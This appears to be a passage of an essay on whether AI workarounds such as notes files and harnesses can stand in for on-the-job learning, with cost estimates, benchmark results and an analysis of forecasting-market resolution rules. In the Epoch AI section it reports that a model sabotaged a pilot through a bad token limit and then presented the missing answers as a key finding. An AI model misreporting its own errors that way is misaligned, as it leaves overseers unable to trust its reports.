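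Deleting the harness would separate two things that are easy to confuse: the assistant's skill at building tools and its knowledge of the firm. If it could rebuild its invoice pipeline in an afternoon, the skill was in its weights. But it would have to interview the clerks again, so its knowledge of the firm was not. That gap mostly doesn't matter for forecasting how quickly AI will spread through offices, but it does matter for forecasting continual learning in the weights.

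Developers are starting to train the building skill itself. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains one model to propose changes to another model's harness, then freezes both and has the first adapt the harness to new tasks. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system that has adopted Continual Harness, and notes that the system's records can serve as training data for later models. The ability that a self-built aid provides may therefore end up in the weights of the next generation of models.

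### How far one success should move a forecast

A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that models will learn on the job natively within three years. A company then announces that its assistant matches the clerks' decisions on 98% of invoices. By Bayes' rule, how much the forecaster should revise the 40% depends on how much more likely this success would be if the native capability were near than if it weren't. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates from data.

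| How the assistant succeeded | Chance of success if the capability is near | Chance of success if it isn't | Forecast after a success | Forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose harness | 0.6 | 0.3 | 57% | 28% |
| Task-specific pipeline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 43% | 31% |

The calculations for the two successes are:

- General-purpose harness: (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 = 57%
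- Task-specific pipeline: (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.74 = 43%

The pipeline is more likely to succeed in either case because the consultant supplies much of what the model lacks, so its success barely changes the forecast. The success of a general-purpose harness depends more on what the model can do, because the harness contains nothing about invoices. In his remarks to The Decoder, Chollet distinguished harnesses made for a benchmark from settings that any customer can use. That distinction would help to decide which row an announcement belongs in.

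People will disagree most about the 0.3. Someone persuaded by *Prosaic Continual Learning* would expect notes to work well whether or not anyone finds a way to update the weights. If they replaced the 0.3 with 0.55, a success would leave the forecast at 42%, almost where it started. Very good notes might even delay the native capability by giving developers less reason to develop it. A success could then be slightly more likely if the capability is far off, in which case it should lower the forecast.

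The histories of reasoning and Pokémon are weak evidence for starting higher than 40%, since both are well known partly because the workaround did end up in the models. To get a fair base rate, a forecaster would need to list the workarounds that developers were using in 2022, including lesser-known ones that stayed in use, and count how many became native within three years.

Two independent successes with general-purpose harnesses would raise the forecast from 40% to 73%. But if two companies use the same model and similar notes files on similar invoices, the second success was likely once the first had happened, so it should raise the forecast much less than an independent one would.

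## Can workarounds transform the economy without native learning?

A firm doesn't much care whether its assistant learned about haulage bills natively, as long as it approves invoices for less than a clerk costs. If workarounds could achieve similar savings in enough jobs, AI might transform the economy before anyone finds a good way for models to learn by updating their weights after release. Patel has argued since 2025 that this won't happen. His critics disagree about whether he is wrong about the models, the costs or how quickly firms change.

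### Saxophones and macrophages

By June 2025, Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he blames the lack of continual learning. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Compacting the session into a summary didn't solve this. Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

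He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A pupil plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the instructions become, no pupil will play well on her first try, because learning to play requires blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting.

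Patel was replying partly to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher. Bricken had said on Patel's podcast that AI could automate white-collar jobs within five years even if progress stalled, because firms could easily collect data on each task. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

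His second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people are useful. Because a laboratory prepares slides in its own way, a model trained for it solves only one small problem, and the next problem needs another training pipeline. He says that a job is made up of a hundred tasks a day that require judgement and local knowledge. These tasks differ between people and from day to day, and none is worth its own pipeline.

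Patel also thinks the AI companies' own spending supports his view. They were buying practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which would be a waste of money if models would soon learn such skills on the job. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but says people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

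In August 2026, Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, repeated the saxophone example with an endless line of beginners and still denied that AIs can do whole jobs as competently as people if they have to pass written notes from session to session. Most of the post is about what would follow once models learn from their work. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but it was still described as a key challenge in a benchmark released in October.

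### Is it a skill issue?

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He suggests that much of the trouble with the podcast tools is a "Skill Issue" on the user's side. If four paragraphs of Patel's rewriting are enough to teach a model his style, Patel could save good examples and load them at the start of every session. An engineer who doesn't want Claude Code to undo an optimisation could explain it in a code comment, as programmers do for each other.

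Mowshowitz also doubts the saxophone example. He argues that a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, let it look up far more, and send in the same pupil in the same mental state as many times as necessary. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program for a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

The robot is an answer to the example but not quite to the argument, because it would be a pipeline full of Mowshowitz's own work and couldn't move on to the clarinet. His point about repeating the lesson is better, because a teacher who can reset the pupil can test each version of the instructions and find out which sentence helped. The example also assumes a complete beginner, whereas a model starting in an accounts office is more like a professional clarinettist picking up a saxophone with a colleague's notes on the fingering. She might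 play quite well that evening, though the notes wouldn't give her the colleague's tone.

Mowshowitz also points out that people are expensive to train. A doctor in the United States needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and many employees don't make their employer a profit for years. Few firms have invested anything comparable in a single AI worker, partly because better models keep coming out. If progress stalled, firms would have more reason to make that investment, and they could copy the trained AI worker.

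Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes a position closer to Patel's. He doubts that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree that are shrinking. He guesses that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix the podcast tools, and that nobody has made this easy for users. He also thinks most useful tasks have a different bottleneck. In mid-2025 models couldn't match a programmer given three hours, and three hours is too short for learning on the job to be the main reason.

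Part of the disagreement is over the word "transform". Patel denies that the models of 2025 would have changed the economy more than the internet did. But his upper limit of 25% for white-collar job losses would allow a loss of a fifth, which most people would call a transformation. Hendrycks and co-authors distinguish human-level AI from economy-level AI for a related reason. Amodei claims that long context may be enough, and Lambert claims that machines needn't learn as people do. Neither claim requires an assistant that resembles an employee.

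### What a pipeline costs

Suppose the biologist spends five hours a week looking for macrophages, and her time costs $50 an hour, or $250 a week. If a specialist firm charges $30,000 to build a pipeline that does the work, the laboratory needs 120 weeks, or more than two years, to get its money back, and it may have changed its microscope by then. If a coding agent can build the pipeline for $1,000, the laboratory gets its money back in four weeks.

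The $1,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so $1,000 pays for 75 million tokens of reading and 10 million of writing. The music editor that a model built for Anthropic's engineer cost only $124. The biologist would also have to help. Labelling 1,000 dots at ten seconds each would take her just under three hours and add about $140.

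Pipelines also need upkeep. Somebody has to check the results and repair the program when a new stain turns the cells a different colour, and the model itself costs money to run. The time to repay is

weeks to repay = building cost / (weekly saving − weekly upkeep)

| Weekly upkeep | Pipeline for $30,000 | Pipeline for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 weeks | 4 weeks |
| $100 | 200 weeks | 7 weeks |
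| $200 | 600 weeks | 20 weeks |
| $250 or more | Never | Never |

Patel argues that a job consists of many small local tasks, that present AI needs separate preparation for each, and that the preparation costs more than it saves. Cheap agents could make only the third premise false. They seem to do so for the macrophages, since the $1,000 pipeline would still pay for itself in under two months with two hours of checking a week. Patel was right at a price of $30,000, and he would usually be right today if human engineers did the preparation.

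The premise about small, changing tasks holds up better. If his hundred things a day is taken literally, each takes about five minutes of an eight-hour day and costs $4. If all of them came back unchanged every working day, a hundred pipelines at $1,000 each would cost $100,000, a little less than the worker's $104,000 a year. At $30,000 each, they would take 29 years to pay for themselves. Cheap agents therefore make it worthwhile to automate even a whole job, provided the tasks stay the same and the pipelines need little upkeep.

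If a task lasts three weeks before it changes, the $1,000 pipeline for the macrophages saves only $750, so it loses money. If one of the five-minute tasks never recurs, its pipeline has to cost less than $4, including the time someone spends explaining the task, which may be longer than doing it would take. A general-purpose assistant with good notes is the only workaround that seems likely to help here, because nobody has to build anything, though it still has to recognise which of its notes apply.

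Building costs could keep falling. If an agent could hear one remark from the biologist, write and test a new tool within a minute, and charge a few cents, it would look from the outside like an employee who listens and learns. In June 2025, Patel considered something similar, a model that turns general feedback into practice problems and trains on them, but thought it sounded really hard. If it worked, it would settle the economic dispute, whether or not anyone called the result native learning.

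Running costs may be harder to avoid. An assistant that reads a million tokens of history before each decision costs $8 per decision at Fable 5.2's list price, before any discount for text it has already read. At 50 decisions a week, that is $400, more than the $250 of labour it replaces. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks. A cheaper model can do some of those tasks, but it may need more help from its harness.

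Native learning would also have costs. A provider serves a model cheaply by answering thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware fully. If learning on the job required a separate full set of weights for each customer, a person using their own set alone might pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. Small adapters would avoid most of this extra cost. Without them, a large bank might have an assistant that learns in its weights while a six-person laboratory keeps using a notes file.

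### Slow adoption or missing ability?

Another reply to Patel is that the models are good enough and firms are slow to change. Reynar (2026), in *AI's payoff needs new factories, and newcomers build them*, cites Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who observes that AI has yet to pay off outside the technology industry. Reynar, whose company sells AI software to businesses, compares this with electricity. In the usual account, factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Reynar argues that AI's benefits will likewise come only after firms reorganise, and that new firms will do so first.

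Patel calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope". He quotes Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy immediately. They arrive without knowing the firm's software or customers, and the firm doesn't reorganize for them. They ask questions, watch others and soon become useful. Byrnes says that an AGI could do whatever they do. Patel adds that an AGI should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes, and the firm could copy an AI worker it had already tested instead of taking on an untested one.

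The comparison slightly overstates how easily immigrants can start work. A foreign doctor usually needs a local licence before she can treat anyone, and an AI would face similar obstacles. Firms also know how to supervise a person and whom to blame for her mistakes. But these obstacles don't explain why a firm that can and wants to use AI for its invoices still employs a clerk to process them.

The two explanations also overlap, since a firm has to reorganise for AI largely because the AI can't learn the job as it stands. Somebody must write down the haulage rule, move the telephone bookings into a system the model can read, and decide which cases go to a person. A worker with human-like learning would adapt to the office without these changes, which supports Byrnes's view of what an AGI would do. The need for these changes also supports Mowshowitz, who expects people to build around what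 models can do "over time" instead of giving up because they don't fit jobs designed for humans. If he is right, workarounds could change the economy a great deal, but only as fast as firms reorganise.

Patel's evidence from revenue is weaker than it seems, because AI companies' revenue can stay far below wages even while workarounds replace a lot of work. He pointed out in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude lower. That shows that firms weren't buying AI as a general substitute for staff. But if an agent's $1,000 pipeline replaces $13,000 a year of labour, the AI company receives at most $1,000.

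### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people have paid for. An agent receives a project's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at that time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement for Fable 5.2.

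A reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), says the index covers 240 projects in 23 fields. At that size, the scores correspond to about 6 successes in 2025 and 99 in 2026. The reader also says that 45.6% of the early failures fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Lack of experience with the client doesn't explain why an agent would deliver half a video or a file that won't open.

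A rise of this size in about a year counts against the view that models can't become much more useful until they learn on the job, and it fits Greenblatt's guess that other weaknesses mattered more. But freelance projects are a favourable case, because the client has already written down what a stranger needs to know and put a price on the result. Patel says most office work lacks this preparation. The index also doesn't measure whether an agent's tenth project for a client is better than its first. Good freelancers often improve in this way, which is one reason clients go back to them.

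### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

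Hong and colleagues graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. Every result would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it, and the unmet requirements may have been the hardest. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

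A graphic design task comes closest to Patel's argument. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a far too cluttered chart, while the staff designer made a simple one. Mowshowitz had recommended putting examples in the context window for Patel's essays, and that approach didn't work here. However, this is only one chart, and the model didn't get feedback about the clutter and a chance to try again. The same model was good enough at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped them from the test and partly automated them in its daily work.

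*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

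That last habit matters more for learning than the scores do. An assistant that can't tell when a colleague's version is better will write the wrong lesson in its notes, and would train itself on the same one if it could update its weights. Apart from revealing that habit, a test with one attempt and no feedback measures the equivalent of an employee's first day. People also fail some tasks on their first day, and firms keep them because they expect improvement by the second month. These scores don't show how much a model with a notes file would improve in that time.

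### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI is about as eager to use AI as a firm can be, so slow adoption can't explain much of what its agents fail to do there. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

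A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. Agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the same October figure. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

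Doubling the success rate like this can more than double the human time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from the beginning. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours of human time, a saving of 6%. At 46%, it takes 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. The saving is almost five times as large, even if the agent learns nothing from one task to the next.

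The rise from 23% to 46% could have several causes. OpenAI had newer models by October, and its harnesses and notes may have improved. After seven months, the researchers would also have a better idea of which tasks to delegate and what to put in the instructions. To isolate what the agents themselves learned, OpenAI could compare the agents' work with and without notes from earlier tasks, as Continual Learning Bench does.

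Other firms can't simply copy the arrangement. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, six times what a $50-an-hour worker costs for eight hours. That expense may well be worthwhile for OpenAI, which doesn't pay list prices for its own models and whose researchers earn far more than $50 an hour, but it would make no sense for processing invoices.

AI research could still matter more to the economy than its share of jobs suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario and whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees with most of Patel's June essay but expects human-like learning by about the end of 2028. He thinks AI will first become superhuman at programming, which will speed up research and lead to the missing kind of learning. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve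 for decades. AI has since solved several famous mathematical problems that had also gone unsolved for decades, which weakens his objection. But mathematics has proof checkers, while a researcher may have to watch a model work for months to find out whether it learns a job well.

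## How do forecasting questions treat systems built from several parts?

A forecasting site has to decide whether something like an AI assistant's notes file counts as memory, because its users have staked money or reputation on the answer. It settles each question by its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as a yes. If two questions have different rules about harnesses or human help, the same event can resolve one as yes and the other as no. This happened in 2025, when AI first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

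### "A single unified software system"

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates, has two long-running questions that people often cite as forecasts of AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would pass a simple Turing test (a conversation in which judges take it for a person), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and master the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed seven months later with harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on a site where people bet mostly play money, gives the full text. The system must pass as human through two hours of questions from judges trying to expose it, direct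 a robot that assembles a model Ferrari, average 90% across a broad set of exams with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

A specialised program might pass any one of these tests, so passing all four is evidence of generality only if the same system does it. Both questions therefore require "a single unified software system". In the harder question, a unified system is one integrated enough that it can, for example, describe its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude systems "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like these four, rather than to add a test of introspection.

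So the rule allows a system to have several parts, as long as none is specialised. It doesn't mention notes files, tools, internet access or cost. It seems to permit a general-purpose harness but not four expert programs behind one chat window.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) shows how easily people overlook the requirement that one system pass every test. It reports a February post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that counted three of the four weaker tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game. But GPT-3 had passed the pronoun test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. The headline describes GPT-4.5 as nearing the milestone, though by this count it had passed only one of the four tests. A newer model could probably pass all three, but somebody would have to run all three on it. The criteria also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams,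 which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Atari game and the word "unified".

Both Metaculus questions were still open on 20 March 2026, with median forecasts of April 2028 for the weaker system and August 2032 for the stronger, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki. The forecast for the weaker system had moved about six months later since the previous autumn, when it was October 2027, during a period of rapid progress. Some of this shift may reflect doubt that anyone would run the required tests, rather than doubt about AI.

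The harder question can resolve in any of three ways: a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The developers' statement could resolve the question before anyone outside the company knew how the system was built. If the question went to a vote, those three people would decide what "unified" means.

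### One Olympiad, several answers

The Olympiad questions are much more specific about procedure, largely because of a bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, put it at 16% or more. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had won gold.

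Christiano later spelled out his terms there. The AI could write proofs in ordinary or formal language. People could translate the problems into formal language, as long as the translation wouldn't meaningfully help a human contestant. For example, they couldn't rewrite "find the smallest such number" as "prove that the smallest such number is 7". The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, the same as the contestants. Its developers had to write the software, choose its settings and build the computer cluster it would run on before the contest.

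Christiano also ruled out running a system on the exam many times and reporting the best result. A system with a 5% chance of winning gold on each run would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of winning at least once in 100 runs. He did let a system try many approaches within the time limit and choose its final answer by an automatic rule. The extra attempts help only if that rule can identify good answers. If a proof checker can do this, they help a great deal, and he was content to count the improvement as the system's own ability.

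The time limit would have disqualified the previous year's best result regardless of its score. Willison notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 systems took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the limit. Some entries still used formal proofs. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the company Harmonic published such proofs for five problems, but people had to rewrite the questions to suit the models.

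The July results settled the mathematics option on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* as a yes. Neither winning model was open-source, so the results didn't settle Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which was still open in August with an estimated date a year away.

Polymarket, where people bet real money, named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize as its outside sources. A "Yes" share would pay a dollar if either body declared a winner. Yudkowsky had complained years earlier that the Grand Challenge called for the AI to be open-source before the contest began. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, which displays Polymarket's trades, shows "Yes" finishing at a tenth of a cent after about $1 million in total trading. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee, together with XTX Markets,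 the firm behind the AIMO prize. Anyone who read only the titles would have thought these markets were about the models that made the news.

Polymarket kept the same rule for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists trades in which "Yes" cost 82 cents. The buyers may have expected an open system to win, or may not have read the rule.

### Disputes over hints and harnesses

The clearest ruling on a harness came in Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), which asked whether members of the public could produce a gold-medal result with an AI they could already use. Its creator resolved it as no on 29 July, citing MathArena's tests of the bare models. When a trader asked why the pipeline that had Gemini 2.5 Pro write, check and revise its own proofs didn't count, the creator answered that its builders had given the model hints and sampled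 a solution 20 times. The creator added, half-jokingly, that a prompt containing the answers would solve all six problems.

He also offered to admit his error and pay everyone who had bet on yes twice their lost winnings if somebody found a prompting strategy that won gold in 2025 and then won gold or came close with the same models in 2026. He thought such a result extraordinarily unlikely.

The ruling was reasonable when he made it, since two of the solutions used hints that people had written after seeing the problems. His other objection is weaker, because MathArena's tests had also used repeated sampling. Later evidence mostly favours the pipeline, which succeeded without the hints and in a later contest. Huang and Yang also report that they had used their verifier since well before the Olympiad. None of this is the test he proposed, but it counts against his belief that only someone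 who knew the solutions could have designed such a strategy.

The same work came up on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, where a trader asked, "How much scaffolding is allowed?" Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the contest, but nobody had published the pipeline. The criteria required the "AI model" to be published in advance and didn't mention scaffolding. The trader, who admitted having a stake in the answer, argued that a later harness should disqualify the result. A literal reading would allow the later harness, because a harness isn't a model, but it would also allow a harness containing the solutions, which nobody wanted.

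Another argument was about timing. In early 2025 a trader on Manifold claimed that a new model that had never seen the 2024 problems should be able to win the bet by solving them. Others replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano agreed with them and said he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad. He had earlier put the chance of success at 8% for a system built before the contest. He said he would have given about 10% if developers had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems, and far more if they could attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

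Metaculus seems to have been more lenient about the equivalent programming contest. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about the International Olympiad in Informatics, and the question resolved with the date 3 February 2025. That contest takes place in summer, so the result presumably came from an earlier year's problems.

Some traders also doubted whether several models could count as one AI. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* ruled that they could, since many systems already contain smaller ones. His rules banned internet access and kept the 4.5-hour sessions, but set no limit on computation. When traders worried that developers might adjust a system after seeing the problems, he acknowledged that outsiders would mostly have to trust the developers. He could have required open code,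 as the Grand Challenge did, but that would have excluded the strongest systems.

Mathematician Terence Tao thinks such details can change what a score means. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes his comparison with a team of school students whose leader gives them several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets them work together, suggests promising approaches, submits only their best answers, or quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. The students still write every solution, but a team that might not reliably win bronze under exam conditions might now win gold. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose developers hadn't disclosed their method before the contest.

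The post replies that nearly all students would still score zero with most of this help. That is a fair point about how impressive the models were, but it doesn't help settle a bet, which can depend on exactly the differences Tao lists. For instance, Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general tips for Olympiad questions. Christiano's terms allow that, since the developers presumably added the tips before the contest, but a rule against all task-specific help would forbid it.

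### Who solved a Millennium problem?

In questions about research, human contributions are harder to separate from the AI's. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts to forecast AI progress. Its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a question from the second round, on the chance that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems to satisfy that wording whichever side is right about where the method came from, as does Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

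Under Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, the origin of the method could decide the outcome. People may design, train and prompt the AI, but it must produce the whole argument, and "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". The Navier–Stokes proof breaks this rule if Buckmaster's account is right, but not if Bubeck's is. The rule is less clear about a prompt that suggests a published method, because the method wouldn't be new but seeing that it applied to this problem might be. The Riemann proof would probably fail, because Alpöge worked on the mathematics. On a related question, Manifold's creator ruled that a person can't provide any part of the solution.

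Other versions require approval from an institution. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* has the same autonomy rule but also requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. This must have looked like the safest way to confirm a proof in 2024, but a computer can now check a proof long before referees finish reviewing it. It is also hard to imagine a journal refereeing anything as long as the Riemann proof, so a forecast on this question depends partly on whether and when a journal would publish the result.

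### What the rules allow

By contrast, one question comes close to testing the bare model. Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* asks whether, at the end of 2026, there will still be such a task that no leading language model can solve. It bans internet access, code interpreters and other outside tools, though a model can reread what it has written. But it allows "the best prompt anyone can find", so a person could put a complete strategy for the task into the prompt and the result would still count as the model's own.

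In this comparison, a dash means that the wording leaves the matter open.

| Question | Tools | Internet | Several models | Task-specific harness | Human help during the run | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both general AI questions, Metaculus | – | – | If unified | Not if it joins specialised parts | Not in the robot test; otherwise – | – |
| Olympiad gold, Christiano's terms, Manifold | Formal proof systems | – | Yes | Yes, if finished before the contest | Translating the problems | Within 4.5 hours a day, on an existing cluster |
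| Olympiad gold in 2025, Manifold | Formal proof systems | No | Yes | – | – | Within 4.5 hours a day |
| Olympiad gold with a public AI, Manifold | – | – | – | – | No hints (by ruling) | – |
| Millennium problem by 2030, Manifold | – | – | – | If it adds no new mathematics | Prompts without new mathematics | – |
| Simple text task, Manifold | No | No | No | Only as a prompt | – | Up to the context window |

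The many dashes are partly due to the age of the questions. In 2020 few people expected one language model to write software, search the web and manage copies of itself, so question writers had little reason to specify whether it was allowed to.

### Two texts applied to three systems

Suppose three systems each achieve the required scores: one model with a notes file, a team of agents with a proof checker, and a pipeline that people built for the test. The table shows how the criteria for general AI and Christiano's terms for the Olympiad apply to each.

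| System | General AI | Olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a notes file | Yes | Yes, if nobody adds to the notes after seeing the problems |
| Team with a proof checker | A judge must decide | Yes, if it chooses its answers automatically and in time |
| Pipeline built for the test | No, if it joins specialised parts | Yes, if people finished it before the contest |

For general AI, the notes file causes little trouble because the same model does all the tasks and can explain what it is doing. It may keep directions for building the car in its notes, since the criteria allow "human-readable instructions". A judge would have to intervene only if the notes contained something like the exam answers.

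The team is harder to classify. Ten copies of one general model that divide the work between them aren't specialised. If one agent handles conversation, another the robot and a third the programming, the team looks like the cobbled-together system that the text excludes. Yet a coordinating agent could explain the reasoning and report on the car, which are the text's examples of being unified. The team would then match the examples but also seem to fall under the exclusion, and the committee would have to decide which to follow.

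The programming test is also a problem for the team, whose main method is to generate several outputs and select the best. The test counts only "top-1" accuracy, which the criteria contrast with that method. A team that writes 50 programs, tests them itself and submits one seems to break that rule, although a human programmer who did the same would be considered careful. Christiano, however, explicitly allows a system to produce many candidate proofs and pick its favourite.

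The general AI criteria were written to exclude a pipeline with a separate module for each of the four tests. The Olympiad question allows a system designed for the contest, as long as its developers finished in time. Huang and Yang's first version fails because of the hints, and the version without hints is a closer case. Christiano would give developers the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week and showed no sign of having adjusted the system. But if he couldn't find out how long a system had run, and it seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume that it had taken more than 4.5 hours. Traders noticed that Huang and Yang gave no running times. Unless they supplied them, Christiano's text would settle the question without anyone having to judge how good the pipeline was.

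### Writing a clearer question

That default rule is worth copying, because developers often don't publish what a judge needs to know. The disputes also show that a question should say which parts make up the system and when they must be final. Saying "model" isn't enough if people can add a harness later. Limits on help are easier to enforce when they specify what the help contains and when people supplied it than when they rely on a general word such as "autonomous". A question should also say how many attempts are allowed and who or what chooses among them.

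Even careful criteria need a judge for the cases they miss, preferably one without a stake in the outcome. The Olympiad bet depended on an admission by one of the two bettors. A version of it for prize money ended in December 2024 without a result because, according to a comment on Manifold, the criteria weren't good enough for that kind of market. On Kalshi, a staff member decides unclear cases, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes how disputes on Polymarket can end up with anonymous holders of a cryptocurrency, who argue them out in an online chatroom.

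For learning on the job, a question about the invoice assistant might read:

> By the end of 2028, will an assistant on general sale make at least 50% fewer errors in its third month at an accounts office than a copy whose notes and history are wiped every evening? The trial must cover three offices that the developer did not choose, and the developer must freeze the harness before the trial starts. Clerks may correct the assistant in ordinary messages, but nobody may edit its code, instructions or notes. The assistant may improve through notes, retrieval or changes to its weights. If nobody has published such a trial, the question resolves as no.

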